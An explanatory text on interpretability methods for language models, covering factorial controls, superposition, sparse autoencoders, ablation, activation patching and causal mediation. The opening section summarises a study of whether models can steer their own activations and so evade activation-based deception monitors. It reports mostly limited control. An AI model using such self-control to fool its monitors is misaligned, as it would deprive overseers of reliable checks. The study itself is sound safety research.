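Researchers can also use several controls to rule out different explanations of a single effect. *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* (Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues, 2026) investigates whether a language model can control its own activations. This matters for safety because some monitors use a model's activations to detect deception, and a model with enough control could evade them.

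In their experiments, a model writes a sentence, receives a score calculated from its activations on that sentence, and tries again. The researchers instruct the model either to raise or to lower the score. They use 42 scores, most of them designed to be hard to guess from the text, and scale each so that the 1st and 99th percentiles of a reference set of sentences are 100 points apart.

A score can change because the conversation is getting longer or because of the instructions. The first control therefore repeats each session with random scores in place of the real ones. Both sessions have these effects, so subtracting the random session removes them.

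Real scores differ from random ones in other ways too. For instance, they resemble each other from one turn to the next, and this might push activations in some direction whatever the model's goal. The second control addresses this by comparing instructions to maximize with instructions to minimize:

$$D = (\text{real}_{\max} - \text{random}_{\max}) - (\text{real}_{\min} - \text{random}_{\min})$$

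$D$ is the interaction from the 2 × 2 design. Suppose a score ends at 57 with real feedback and 55 with random feedback when the instructions are to maximize it, and at 55.5 and 55 when they are to minimize it. Real feedback then raises the score by 2 points under instructions to maximize and by 0.5 under instructions to minimize, so $D$ is 1.5. The half point that real feedback adds under both instructions cancels out.

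A model could produce a large $D$ without controlling its activations, by learning from the conversation which sentences score well. The third control therefore has a second model write the sentences, while the scores still come from the first model's activations. The second model can learn from the scores but has no access to those activations. If access helps, the first model should move the scores further than an equally skilled second model does.

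After 20 turns, Gemma-4-31B had moved its own scores by 24 points in the instructed direction and Qwen3.5-27B by 11, while three other models had moved theirs by no more than a point. The control was necessary because Gemma and Qwen moved other models' scores by similar amounts. Baldelli and colleagues used the pairs with an outside writer to estimate how skilled each writer was and how easily each model's scores moved. From these estimates they predicted how far each model would move its own scores, and no model did significantly better than predicted.

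Comparing writers can't detect a change in how a model processes a sentence if that change doesn't depend on who wrote it. A second experiment therefore removed the choice of words by putting the same sentence in the model's reply at every turn. Three models still showed an effect after 30 turns. Qwen3.5-27B had the largest $D$, at 1.8 points, while Qwen3.6-27B reached 1.1 and Gemma-4-31B only 0.4. The other seven models stayed within 0.2 points of zero. Most of the 24 points therefore probably came from choosing better sentences, but word choice can't explain the small effect that remains.

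Each subtraction removes only what is the same in both conditions. Baldelli and colleagues acknowledge that random scores might affect a model differently when the task is to maximize than when it is to minimize, and that difference would remain in $D$. They therefore trust only effects that last for many turns and remain after averaging over many scores.

### What extra treatments cost

A full factorial design with $k$ two-valued properties has $2^k$ conditions. Three properties give 8 conditions and five give 32, but ten give 1,024, which require 102,400 inputs at 100 per condition. The number grows faster with more values per property. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026), which measures models' performance rather than their activations, crosses three values each of format, persona and urgency, making 27 conditions. Baldelli and colleagues needed 168,000 sessions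 for their first experiment because they crossed five writers, five subjects, 42 scores, 20 opening sentences, two goals, real and random feedback, and instructions that did or didn't explain the score.

Researchers can test fewer combinations if they assume that there are no interactions among three or more properties. Ten properties have ten main effects and 45 interactions between pairs, and estimating only those takes at least 56 well-chosen conditions. If larger interactions do exist, they will distort the estimates.

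Interactions among three properties are also easy to misread. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* subtracts the three separate effects from the combined effect and calls the remainder the three-way interaction. Suppose a unit has an activation of 0 at baseline, 1 with any one of properties A, B and C, 3 with A and B, 2 with either other pair, and 4 with all three. Subtracting the separate effects, which total 3, leaves a remainder of 1. But A and B produce that extra 1 even without C, so the true three-way interaction, which also excludes the interactions between pairs, is zero.

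More effects also mean more tests. A design with ten properties has 1,023 main effects and interactions. Testing all of them in a model with 131,072 units takes about 134 million tests, of which about 6.7 million would be significant by chance at the 0.05 level. Researchers can run fewer tests by deciding in advance which few interactions matter.

Some combinations of treatments can't exist. A story can't contain a false belief without someone to hold it, so no experiment can fully cross "false belief" with "contains a person". Others are possible but so strange that a model may respond mainly to the strangeness. Jabberwocky has this problem because a tokenizer breaks its invented words into rare fragments. The interaction S − W − J + N then includes any effect of those fragments that differs between grammatical and scrambled text.

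Properties can also be hard to vary separately. *AutoLexSteer* (2026) notes that contrasting prompts often differ in length, syntax, vocabulary, answer format and task framing, as well as in the intended concept. If two properties correlate at 0.9 across the inputs, separating their effects takes about five times as many inputs as if they were uncorrelated. If the properties always occur together, more data can't separate their effects.

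Changing the syntax of a phrase usually changes its meaning too, so Law and Pylkkänen (2021), in *Lists with and without Syntax*, compared responses to the same three nouns, "lamps, dolls, guitars", in a sentence about a man who hoarded them and in a longer list of unrelated nouns. The nouns don't combine with one another into phrases in either condition, but only the sentence places them in a larger grammatical structure. About 250 to 300 milliseconds after a word appeared, brain activity was higher for the lists in sentences. The design would suit a language model well, since a researcher can record at the same tokens in both conditions. However, the sentence still gives the nouns a role in an event, so the design doesn't hold meaning completely constant.

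Finally, treatments can affect one another if they share a context window, the text a model can take into account at once. If a model reads a false-belief story and then a photograph story, the first is still in its context when it processes the second. Giving each input a fresh context avoids this. If the treatment is a sequence, as in neurofeedback, the control has to be a sequence of the same length. When Baldelli and colleagues used the scores of safety monitors as feedback, the scores for a single repeated sentence drifted by tens of points during a session, whether the feedback was real or random. If they had told a model to maximize the score in the first half of a conversation and minimize it in the second, that drift could easily have hidden an effect of 2 points.

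## When one unit responds to several features

Even a careful factorial design tests only the properties that the researcher chose to vary. A unit that responds to grammar in such an experiment may also respond to dates, recipes or French, and the experiment wouldn't reveal it. The experiment would still have correctly shown that grammar changes the unit's activation, but a researcher couldn't use the unit's activation on other text to measure how grammatical that text is.

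### Mixed selectivity in the brain

Neuroscientists encountered this problem in the prefrontal cortex, a brain region involved in working memory and decisions. In *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks*, Rigotti, Barak and colleagues (2013) analysed recordings from monkeys remembering sequences of objects. Individual neurons responded to mixtures of several aspects of the task, and the mixtures varied from neuron to neuron with no obvious pattern. The researchers could decode every relevant aspect from the whole population, even after removing the single neurons' selectivity for that aspect. So a contrast of zero in each neuron doesn't prove that the population lacks the information.

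Mixing is linear if a neuron's response is the sum of each property's separate effect, and nonlinear if the properties interact. Rigotti and colleagues argue that nonlinear mixing is useful because it lets a downstream neuron compute more functions by taking a weighted sum of its inputs. Let $p$ and $q$ each be 1 when a property is present and 0 when it is absent, and suppose the downstream neuron should fire when exactly one of the two is present. No weighted sum of $p$ and $q$ does this, since two properties that each raise the sum alone will raise it further together. If another neuron is active only when both are present, its activity supplies the term $pq$, and the sum $p + q - 2pq$ works. In the monkeys, the population's response patterns became much less varied on trials where the animals made mistakes.

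Evidence conflicts on how common nonlinear mixing is. The review *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches* says linear mixing is only marginal in recordings, whereas *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity in the Dorsolateral Prefrontal than Posterior Parietal* found only limited nonlinear mixing in the two areas it compared. *Sequential neuronal processing of number values, abstract decision, and action* found mixed neurons alongside neurons that responded only to a number or only to a decision.

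Simulated networks vary just as much. In *A geometric framework for understanding dynamic information integration in context-dependent computation*, about 22% of the units in a trained network responded to both the current rule and the stimulus. *Reservoir Computing Properties of Neural Dynamics in Prefrontal Cortex* simulated a reservoir, a network whose internal connections are random and fixed, and found nonlinear mixing in 99.9% of its 1,000 neurons. Mixing can therefore arise even when the internal connections are untrained, so finding it in a unit is not evidence that the unit combines the properties for a purpose.

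### Three features in two units

One reason a single unit in an artificial network can respond to several features is superposition, where the network represents more features than it has units. A feature here is a property of the input that the network represents as a direction in the space of activations. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small networks to pass a list of features through a smaller number of units and reconstruct the list. With five features and two units, the network kept only the two most important features when all five were always active. When each was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, and at 90% it kept all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

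Three equally important, rarely active features in two units form an equilateral triangle:

| Feature | Effect on unit 1 | Effect on unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.87 |

A treatment that adds only B lowers unit 1 by 0.5 and raises unit 2 by 0.87. Both units have a contrast, but neither stands for B. Unit 1 responds twice as strongly to A, and C lowers unit 2 by as much as B raises it. A researcher who had labelled unit 2 a B detector would mistake the appearance of C for the loss of B, because both lower the unit's activation.

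The network can still recover the features. For each one, it multiplies the two activations by the numbers in that feature's row and adds the results. If only B is present, the results are 1 for B and −0.5 for both A and C, and replacing the negative values with zero leaves the right answer. The method works only because the features seldom occur together. If A and B are both present, each comes out at 0.5. If all three are present, both units are at zero and none of the features can be recovered. Elhage and colleagues call this overlap "interference". Because of it, an experiment on these two units can't distinguish adding A and B together from removing C, since both change the activations in exactly the same way.

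Larger layers have less interference because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of units. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) notes that some overlap is unavoidable once the represented features outnumber the units. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) describes how this overlap grows as a network packs more features into the same space. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear which of their toy-model results carry over to real networks.

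Even a network with at least as many units as features can mix features within a unit, if the features don't line up with the units. Elhage and colleagues expect features to line up better with the neurons inside a transformer's feed-forward step, because a nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately. No such function acts on a block's output. Someone could rotate all the output vectors, undo the rotation in the weights that receive them, and get a network that behaves identically but has different units. In the triangle, turning the axes by 120 degrees would give B a unit of its own and spread A over both. AlKhamissi and colleagues recorded block outputs for their language localizer, so the architecture gave no particular reason to look at single units.

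### The difference between means as a direction

A researcher who doubts that single units are meaningful can combine the contrasts for all units in a layer into a vector $d$, the layer's mean activation vector on the treatment inputs minus its mean on the controls. In the triangle, a treatment that adds B gives $d = (-0.5,\ 0.87)$, which is the direction of B. Researchers used the same technique in older work on word embeddings (vectors that represent words), where they subtracted the vector for "woman" from the vector for "man" to get a gender direction.

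To run a contrast on the direction, the researcher scales $d$ to length 1 and takes its dot product with each new input's activations. This gives each input one score, and Welch's t-test can compare the scores in the two conditions. Each layer then needs one test instead of thousands. The inputs have to be new because $d$ also reflects chance differences between the conditions in the old inputs.

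The gain can be large when a response is weak and widespread. Suppose a layer has 4,096 units that vary independently with a standard deviation of 1, and the treatment raises 400 of them by 0.1. With 240 inputs per condition, each of the 400 has an expected t of about 1.1, far below any threshold that corrects for thousands of tests. If the researcher estimates $d$ from those inputs and projects the activations from 240 new inputs per condition onto it, the expected t is about 7, even though most of the estimated $d$ is noise. The expected t would be about 22 if the researcher used the exact direction.

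Because $d$ adds together the effects of everything that differs between the conditions, a confound can make it misleading. Suppose all the treatment inputs contain B, but half of them also contain A. The average difference is then $(0,\ 0.87)$. Only unit 2 shows a difference, so it looks like a clean detector of the treated property, but this is due to the confound.

### Contrasts on sparse-autoencoder features

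A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to recover the separate features. It takes a vector of activations $h$, computes a longer list $z$ in which most entries are zero, and rebuilds the original from it:

$$z = g(E^{\top}h + b_e), \qquad \hat{h} = Dz + b_d$$

$E$ and $D$ are matrices of learned weights, $b_e$ and $b_d$ are learned offsets, and $g$ is a function that sets most entries to zero, for example by keeping only the 20 largest. Training makes $\hat{h}$ as close to $h$ as possible while keeping few entries of $z$ active. Each entry of $z$ is a feature, and the matching column of $D$ is its direction.

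The researcher records activations on the treatment and control inputs, passes them through the trained autoencoder, and compares the two conditions feature by feature. To interpret a selected feature, the researcher looks at the inputs that activate it most. Because the autoencoder processes each input separately, it can separate changes that $d$ combines. If an autoencoder had learned the three directions of the triangle, its average activations on the confounded treatment inputs above would be 0.75 for B and 0.25 for A, so the researcher would see that A had changed as well.

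Mencattini, Cadei and Locatello (2025), in *Exploratory Causal Inference in SAEnce*, cite studies in which autoencoders found seemingly interpretable features in networks with random weights, or failed to isolate single concepts. Their own paper addresses a subtler problem, which is that a feature that responds mainly to one concept usually responds a little to others.

### When every feature appears to respond

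The treatment in Mencattini and colleagues' experiments is something done to ants, or a simulated equivalent, rather than a change to a network's input. They use the network and autoencoder only to measure videos and photographs of the two groups. The statistics are the same as in an experiment on the network itself, with two sets of inputs and a test on every feature.

Suppose one feature tracks the true effect and thousands of others respond to it slightly. A feature's expected t-statistic grows with the square root of the number of inputs, while the Bonferroni threshold depends only on the number of tests. With 9,216 features, the threshold is about 4.55. A feature whose mean activation differs between conditions by 0.1 standard deviations would typically reach it at about 4,100 inputs per condition, and one with a difference of 0.01 at about 410,000. With enough data or a strong enough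 treatment, every slightly entangled feature passes the threshold. Mencattini and colleagues call this a paradox, because a better experiment gives a less interpretable result. Correcting for multiple comparisons doesn't help, since these features' responses are real.

Their solution, Neural Effect Search, removes one effect at a time. For example, a treatment might raise the share of people wearing glasses from 30% to 70%. One feature is 1 on photographs with glasses and 0 on the rest, so its contrast is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. Another is mainly about books, but averages 0.2 on photographs with glasses and 0 on the rest, so its contrast is 0.14 − 0.06 = 0.08. The search first selects the significant feature with the largest contrast, which here is the glasses feature. It then divides all the photographs into two groups by that feature's value and compares treatment with control inside each group.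 The book feature averages 0.2 in both conditions among people with glasses and 0 in both among the others, so its contrast disappears. If the treatment separately made hats more common, the hat feature keeps its contrast and the search selects it next. The search then divides the photographs by both features and continues until no significant difference remains.

Dividing inputs by something that the treatment affects can also create differences between the treatment and control groups. In the paper's simulation, the treatment doesn't affect smiling, but smiling people are more likely to wear glasses in some settings. When the treatment raises the chance of glasses by 20 points, 60% of the people with glasses smile in the treatment group and 67% in the control group, so a smile feature would show a contrast among people with glasses. The proof that the search finds the right features assumes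 that this bias is small and that each affected property has a main feature of its own.

The simulation used labelled photographs of celebrities, with glasses and hats as the two true effects. As the number of photographs or the strength of the effect grew, ordinary tests found both main features but also returned more and more others, which the search largely avoided. When limited to two features, the ordinary tests found the stronger effect, then usually chose another feature that partly responded to it over the main feature of the weaker effect. With only 30 photographs the paradox didn't arise, and looser tests could be more useful. When the treatment had no effect, the search returned no features.

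The results held with a second vision model and with autoencoders of several sizes, but not with an autoencoder that used a different function for $g$. That autoencoder's best hat feature scored 0.27 at identifying hats, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.84 in the main experiment. It had no main feature for hats, so the search could not return a correct result. A researcher can check whether a main feature exists only by labelling the property, which an exploratory experiment is meant to avoid.

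The real experiment had 44 videos of ants that had received either a treatment or a control substance. The search returned two of 4,608 features. One was most active when ants groomed, a behaviour that earlier studies with hand-labelled videos had found the treatment to affect. The other responded to a black mark on the background, which by chance appeared only in videos from one condition. Finding that flaw in the design is useful. But the researchers dropped the Bonferroni correction because they had so few videos. Without it, about 230 features would pass the test by chance, so the evidence that the treatment affects grooming comes mostly from the earlier studies.

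The search doesn't transfer directly to a localizer. In the simulation, some control photographs also show glasses, but in a language localizer one condition contains only sentences and the other only lists of non-words. A feature that marked sentences perfectly would split the inputs into exactly those two conditions, so neither group would contain inputs from both conditions to compare. The method suits treatments that make features more or less common, such as polite and rude versions of a request when the researcher records activations on the model's replies.

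### One direction, several meanings

Naming a unit, direction or autoencoder feature after the inputs that activate it most has misled researchers. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied BERT, an early transformer that represents each sentence as 768 numbers. Among sentences from the website Quora, those that most activated neuron 221 were questions about the meaning of songs. Among sentences from Wikipedia, they began with dates and described historical events. Among sentences from novels, they described characters taking a document from a briefcase or a walkie-talkie from a coat.

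Neuron 221 was typical. The researchers judged sets of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences were top-activating or random. Both judges found a pattern in 80% of the sets that most activated a neuron, but in only 14% of the random sets. Each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns across four sources of text. Random directions produced patterns 82% of the time, just as often as neurons did, so a convincing pattern did not show that a direction was special.

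The triangle shows how this can happen. Along the direction $(0.5,\ 0.87)$, A and B both score 0.5. If a collection of texts contains A but not B, the top-scoring texts all contain A, and if it contains B but not A, they all contain B. Bolukbasi and colleagues, writing before the toy models, stressed a different cause. BERT gives similar sentences similar vectors, so the most extreme sentences in almost any direction tend to resemble one another, and each source of text occupies its own region of the space. They also suspected that the judges sometimes saw patterns that weren't there.

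Some directions did keep a meaning across sources. For 915 common tokens, the researchers checked whether each token became steadily more or less frequent as a neuron's activation rose. This was true of 23% to 30% of token-neuron pairs within any one source, but only 1.9% of pairs in all four sources, which is still far more than chance would produce.

A treatment-control contrast is stronger evidence than a list of top-activating sentences because it includes a control. But if all the stimuli come from one source, the contrast can yield a direction that separates the conditions only within that source, and held-out items from the same source won't reveal the problem. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing on several datasets. A researcher studying false beliefs could build matched conditions from short stories, news reports and conversations, then check whether a direction found in one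 also separates the conditions in the other two.

### Single neurons reconsidered

By 2026 many researchers had moved from neurons to autoencoder features because they believed each neuron responded to too many different things to be useful. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that part of the problem was where earlier studies had measured activation. The feed-forward step in Llama 3.1 8B expands each token's vector from 4,096 numbers to 14,336, one per neuron, applies a nonlinear function, and compresses the result back to 4,096. Earlier comparisons with autoencoders had used the compressed output, whereas Arora and colleagues used the neurons' activations before compression.

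Their main test was subject-verb agreement. After "The athlete that the managers like", for example, the model should give "does" a higher probability than "do". They scored each neuron on 300 pairs of sentence openings that differed in whether a noun was singular or plural. They then kept the highest-scoring neurons and fixed the others at their average activations. Keeping about 200 neurons preserved nearly all of the model's preference for the right verb on new pairs, and fixing only those neurons removed nearly all of it. Autoencoder features did no better for the same number of units. With an older scoring method, the compressed outputs had needed about 100 times as many units as the neurons. Neurons also had an advantage over compressed outputs in two Gemma 2 models.

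"Sparse" here means that a task needs few neurons, but each of those neurons can still have several meanings. A neuron that matters for agreement might also matter for many other tasks. The sentences also came from only four templates, so the warning from BERT applies. Some neurons had recognizable roles. When the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, the researchers found neurons associated with Texas and others with naming a capital, although they picked these 23 neurons by hand from 257.

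Given this result, neurons inside the feed-forward step are a reasonable place to start for unit-level contrasts. They need no extra training, and using them avoids an autoencoder's reconstruction errors. The case for single units in a block's output is weaker. A difference-in-means direction suits that location better because the direction stays the same when the axes are rotated.

Arora and colleagues didn't choose their neurons by contrast alone, however. For a pair of inputs $x$ and $x'$, a neuron's score was

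$$\bigl(v(x) - v(x')\bigr) \times \frac{\partial m}{\partial v}$$

where $v$ is its activation and $m$ is the model's preference for the right verb. The difference in activation is the contrast for that pair, and the derivative estimates how much the preference changes when the activation does. A neuron with a contrast of 3 and a derivative of 0 scores 0, while one with a contrast of 0.2 and a derivative of 5 scores 1. A localizer that used only the size of the contrast would rank them the other way round.

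## Testing whether the responding units cause the behaviour

A unit can respond strongly to a treatment without affecting what the network does. Its outgoing weights may be close to zero, or a later layer may cancel its contribution. In *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. Someone with the right instruments could work out from the ripples the word they spelled, even though the pond doesn't use that information.

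A unit can also affect the output without responding to the treatment. Suppose a unit has an activation of 5 on every input and later layers depend on that constant value. Its contrast is zero for any treatment, yet setting its activation to zero could disrupt everything the network does. A researcher has to change the activation and measure the output to find out whether the output depends on it.

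### Ways of changing an activation

The main interventions differ in the input they start from and the value they give the unit.

| Intervention | Input | New value of the unit |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | treatment | 0 |
| Mean ablation | treatment | its average over many inputs |
| Resample ablation | treatment | its value on another input, drawn at random |
| Counterfactual ablation | treatment | its value on the matched control |
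| Activation patching | control | its value on the matched treatment |

In each case, the researcher compares the output with that of an ordinary run on the same input. Many papers call both of the methods in the last two rows "activation patching", so readers may need to check which direction a study used.

Zero ablation is the simplest method, but the unit may never have an activation of zero on real text. If a unit has an activation of 4 on the treatment, "The keys on the cabinet", and 3 on the control, "The key on the cabinet", counterfactual ablation lowers it by 1 and zero ablation lowers it by 4. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, point out that zero ablation changes different units by different amounts, which the researcher doesn't choose. For another unit, at 4 on the treatment and −4 on the control, zero ablation lowers the activation by half as much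 as counterfactual ablation does. Comparing the two units' importance by zero ablation would therefore be unfair.

Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, consider mean ablation more principled than zero ablation. Mean ablation can still set a unit to a value it never normally takes. For example, a unit that is at 0 on half of all inputs and at 10 on the rest would be set to 5. Both methods also remove all the information a unit carries, including information irrelevant to the task. In a sentence about a dog, ablating a unit that detects the word "dog" may make "is" less likely than "are", although the unit has no general role in subject-verb agreement. Counterfactual ablation avoids this problem because "dog" appears in both inputs in the pair. However, it misses units that the task needs but that have the same activation in both conditions.

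Patching takes three runs. In Millière and Buckner's example, the researcher runs "The capital of France is" and stores the activations, then runs "The capital of Germany is" to see the normal answer. The third run repeats the Germany prompt with one component's activation replaced by the stored one. If the answer changes from Berlin to Paris, the component carries information that the model uses to name the capital. This specific change is better evidence than a fall in accuracy, because almost any damage can cause wrong answers but few changes would make the model answer "Paris".

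Even patching puts the network in an unnatural state. The new value occurs on real text, but one unit may now indicate a plural subject while all the others indicate a singular one. The problem is worse when researchers train a direction to have the largest possible effect and then patch along it. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) found that such training can inflate the effect, partly by changing where the model attends in ways that swapping the whole activation does not.

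### Direct and indirect effects

Causal mediation analysis divides the effect of a treatment into a part that passes through a chosen unit, called the mediator, and a part that goes around it. Let $Y(i, M_j)$ be the output when the network receives input $i$ (1 for treatment, 0 for control) and the mediator has the value it would take on input $j$. Then

$$\text{total effect} = Y(1, M_1) - Y(0, M_0)$$

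$$\text{indirect effect} = Y(0, M_1) - Y(0, M_0)$$

$$\text{direct effect} = Y(1, M_0) - Y(0, M_0)$$

Activation patching measures the indirect effect. To measure the direct effect, the researcher gives the network the treatment but holds the mediator at its control value.

Suppose $Y$ is the model's score for "are" minus its score for "is", so that a positive value means it picks "are":

| | Mediator at control value | Mediator at treatment value |
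|---|---|---|
| "The key on the cabinet" | −4 | −2 |
| "The keys on the cabinet" | −3 | 2 |

The total effect is 2 − (−4) = 6. The indirect effect is −2 − (−4) = 2 and the direct effect is −3 − (−4) = 1, which add up to 3. The remaining 3 is the interaction, 2 − (−3) − (−2) + (−4), calculated as in a 2 × 2 factorial design. The interaction might come from a later neuron that fires only when both the mediator and some other part of the network indicate a plural.

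Because of the interaction, patching and ablating this unit give different results. Patching it into the control run raises the score by 2, and the model still picks "is". Counterfactual ablation in the treatment run lowers the score by 2 − (−3) = 5 and changes the answer from "are" to "is". A researcher who counted changed answers would call the unit irrelevant after the first experiment and essential after the second. Patching can also have the larger effect. If either of two units is enough to produce "are", patching one of them has the full effect, while ablating only one has no effect.

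*Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) brought this analysis to research on language models from fields such as medicine. A drug, for example, might act on a disease directly and also cause headaches, and the aspirin patients take for the headaches affects the disease too. A patient in a trial either takes the drug or doesn't. With a network, a researcher can run the same sentence with or without the change to the input and, in each case, set the units' activations to the values they have with or without that change, which includes two combinations that never occur naturally.

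Vig and colleagues studied gender bias in GPT-2. After "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%. When they replaced "nurse" with "man", the probabilities were 31.5% and 2.4%, so the ratio of "he" to "she" rose from 0.14 to 13.1. They measured effects as proportional changes in this ratio, and tested how much of the effect passed through each neuron. The largest effects were in the word embeddings and the first layer. This is partly because of the method, since replacing all the activations at the changed word that early in the network amounts to changing the word.

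Their results for attention heads are more informative. On sentences in which "she" or "he" could refer to either of two people, patching 10 of the 144 heads in the small GPT-2 had as much effect as patching them all. The sum of the heads' separate effects was within about 11% of their joint effect. Vig and colleagues also found that direct and indirect effects roughly added up to the total, which they called surprising in a nonlinear model. Interactions as large as the one in the table can therefore occur but don't always, and measuring all four outputs shows whether one is present.

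### Estimating every unit's effect at once

Patching each of 131,072 units separately takes 131,072 runs for every pair of inputs. Attribution patching replaces these with an estimate:

$$\text{estimated effect of unit } u = \bigl(a_u(x_1) - a_u(x_0)\bigr) \times \frac{\partial Y}{\partial a_u}$$

Here $x_1$ is the treatment input, $x_0$ is the control, and the derivative is the rate at which the output changes with the unit's activation in the control run. One run on each input gives all the differences, and one backward pass, the calculation used in training, gives all the derivatives. Arora and colleagues used a score of this form to find neurons for subject-verb agreement.

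The estimate assumes that the output changes at a constant rate from the control value to the treatment value. This is often false for attention. Suppose a head gives a token 1% of its attention in the control run, and the treatment raises the score that determines this share by 6. The share rises to about 80%, but the linear estimate is a rise of only 6 percentage points, because at 1% the share is growing by only about 1 percentage point per unit of score. *AtP* (2024) found many false negatives of this kind, and greatly reduced them by recalculating the attention exactly and using the linear estimate only for the rest of the network.

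Overestimates are common too. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared the estimated effects of connections between components with the effects measured by real patching. The two were fairly weakly correlated (R² = 0.27), and the estimates were typically about twice the true effect.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, traced most of the error to how the rest of the network responds to the change, rather than to the curve of the patched unit's own function. Correcting for the unit's own curve made the estimates worse. They instead add a second-order term to the estimate, $\tfrac{1}{2}h\delta^2$ for a single unit, where $\delta$ is the difference in activation and $h$ is how fast the derivative changes. For example, with a difference of 2 and a derivative of 0.5, the first estimate is 1. If $h$ is −0.4, the correction is −0.8 and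 the new estimate is 0.2. The size of the correction relative to the first estimate, here 0.8, can be used as a warning, since a value near 1 means the error may be as large as the estimate. Applying the correction in five smaller steps reduced the error by up to 82% on Llama-3.1-8B.

According to Zhang and Wang, researchers usually shortlist units using estimates that take little compute, then intervene directly only on the shortlisted units. Direct intervention will expose false positives on the shortlist, but not units that the estimates missed.

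### Is the damage specific?

Suppose that ablating a set of units, A, lowers a model's grammar score by 30 points and its arithmetic score by 2. This result, called a single dissociation, might mean that the model uses A for grammar, but grammar might just be more fragile, so that any damage would lower its score more. Ablating another set, B, can settle this. If it lowers arithmetic by 25 points and grammar by 3, the two results together are a double dissociation. Fragility can't explain both, because grammar would have to be both more and less fragile than arithmetic.

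A double dissociation shows that each task depends on some units that the other can mostly do without, but the two tasks may still share other units. Small losses also need as much care as large ones. A loss of 2 percentage points on 50 arithmetic questions is one question, and a test this small gives only weak evidence that arithmetic is intact.

Ablating the same number of random units shows how much harm any ablation of that size does. The random units should come from the same layers and have activations of similar size, because setting a unit from 50 to 0 is a much larger change than setting one from 0.1 to 0. The number of random draws also matters, because a draw can include units that the model needs for everything. If a model has ten such units, a random 1% of units will include at least one of them about 10% of the time, and the chance that this happens in at least one of three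 draws is 26%.

Random units are also a weak comparison, since most of them have little to do with any particular task. Even so, the theory-of-mind units in the study by Jamaa and colleagues didn't reliably have a larger effect than random units. A stricter comparison uses units that are as important to the model's output in general as the responding units but don't respond to the treatment.

### When other units seem to compensate

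Ablation can underestimate a unit's contribution because other parts of the network may compensate for its removal. *The Hydra Effect* (2023), a study of how language models recall facts, found that removing one attention layer caused another to increase its effect on the output. Researchers call this self-repair. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found it in many later layers of different models, though it was noisy, incomplete and stronger for some attention heads than for others.

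Self-repair is puzzling because nobody ablates a model's layers during training, so the model has no obvious reason to learn a backup. Ahmad and colleagues offer an explanation that doesn't involve a backup. Suppose one unit adds 5 to the score of the right answer and a later unit always subtracts 40% of whatever the first adds, leaving a total of 3. Removing the first unit also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by 3 instead of 5. The later unit appears to have made up the other 2 points, but it has only stopped subtracting them.

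To test this, they had four models judge statements true or false, and found one or two neurons in each that carried slightly more than half of the effect on the verdict. They then moved these neurons in steps from their value on one statement towards their value on its opposite, and measured what later units contributed at each step. The contributions changed roughly in a straight line, whereas a backup that switches on when needed should do nothing at first and then jump. Of 81 later units and directions, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those worked against the main neurons. Lines fitted to three steps also predicted the steps in between fairly well.

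That is good evidence against a switch in this task. The proportion of opposing units may differ elsewhere, because the researchers considered only candidates whose output weights promote or suppress words for truth and falsity. Some of these candidates had no effect on the verdict in the intact model, even though their weights suggested an obvious role.

A small drop in performance after ablating a unit doesn't show that the unit contributed little, because other units may compensate for its removal. Researchers can check for this by also ablating the units they suspect of compensating, or by recording how later units' contributions change.

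### Grammar neurons and personality neurons

Saki Norouzi, Masjedi and Hitzler (2025), in *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs*, looked for neurons in Llama-3-8B that determine whether the next word is a noun, verb, adjective or adverb. They used unfinished sentences whose next word was very likely to belong to a particular one of these classes. For each sentence, they estimated every neuron's contribution to the prediction, using a gradient method that averages over several steps. They kept the neurons that most often ranked near the top for each word class, then dropped those that were about equally common for all four. This left 5,228 neurons, or 1.1% of the total.

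They disabled these neurons and counted how often the predicted word changed class, using 200 test sentences for each.

| Expected word | Changed class: selected neurons disabled | Changed class: random neurons disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Adjective | 59.2% | 4.1% |
| Verb | 46.3% | 4.5% |
| Adverb | 37% | 0.85% |
| Noun | 22.3% | 4.9% |
| Average | 41.2% | 3.6% |

The difference is far too large to be chance, and the random neurons were matched by layer. But Saki Norouzi and colleagues had selected neurons for their influence on the output, so disabling them was bound to affect the output more than disabling random ones. A fairer comparison would have used equally influential neurons that weren't tied to a word class. The researchers also appear to have disabled all 5,228 neurons together. To find a double dissociation, they would have had to disable the verb neurons and the noun neurons separately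 and show that each set mainly affected its own class. The result shows that the model's choice of word class depends heavily on about 1% of its neurons, but those neurons may also have many other functions.

Harada and Hamada (2026), in *Psychological Concept Neurons*, chose units by their response instead. They gave models 60 statements from a personality questionnaire and asked which of five traits, such as extraversion or agreeableness, each statement described. For each trait, they ranked the units in the feed-forward steps by how well their activations separated that trait's statements from the rest. They then tried to make Llama-3-8B assign statements to the wrong trait by setting the top 30% of units for the wrong trait to very high values and those for the true trait to very low ones.

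They first measured the effect with a probe, a simple classifier trained to read the trait from the activations of one layer. Intervening in layer 16 changed the probe's prediction to the intended trait in up to about 80% of trials, and rarely to any other trait. They also measured the effect on the label that the model itself produced. Intervening in layer 16 alone had almost no effect on this label. Even intervening in the top 30% of units across the whole model changed it to the intended trait in at most about 50% of trials, and for some traits the label changed nearly as often to a wrong one, frequently extraversion.

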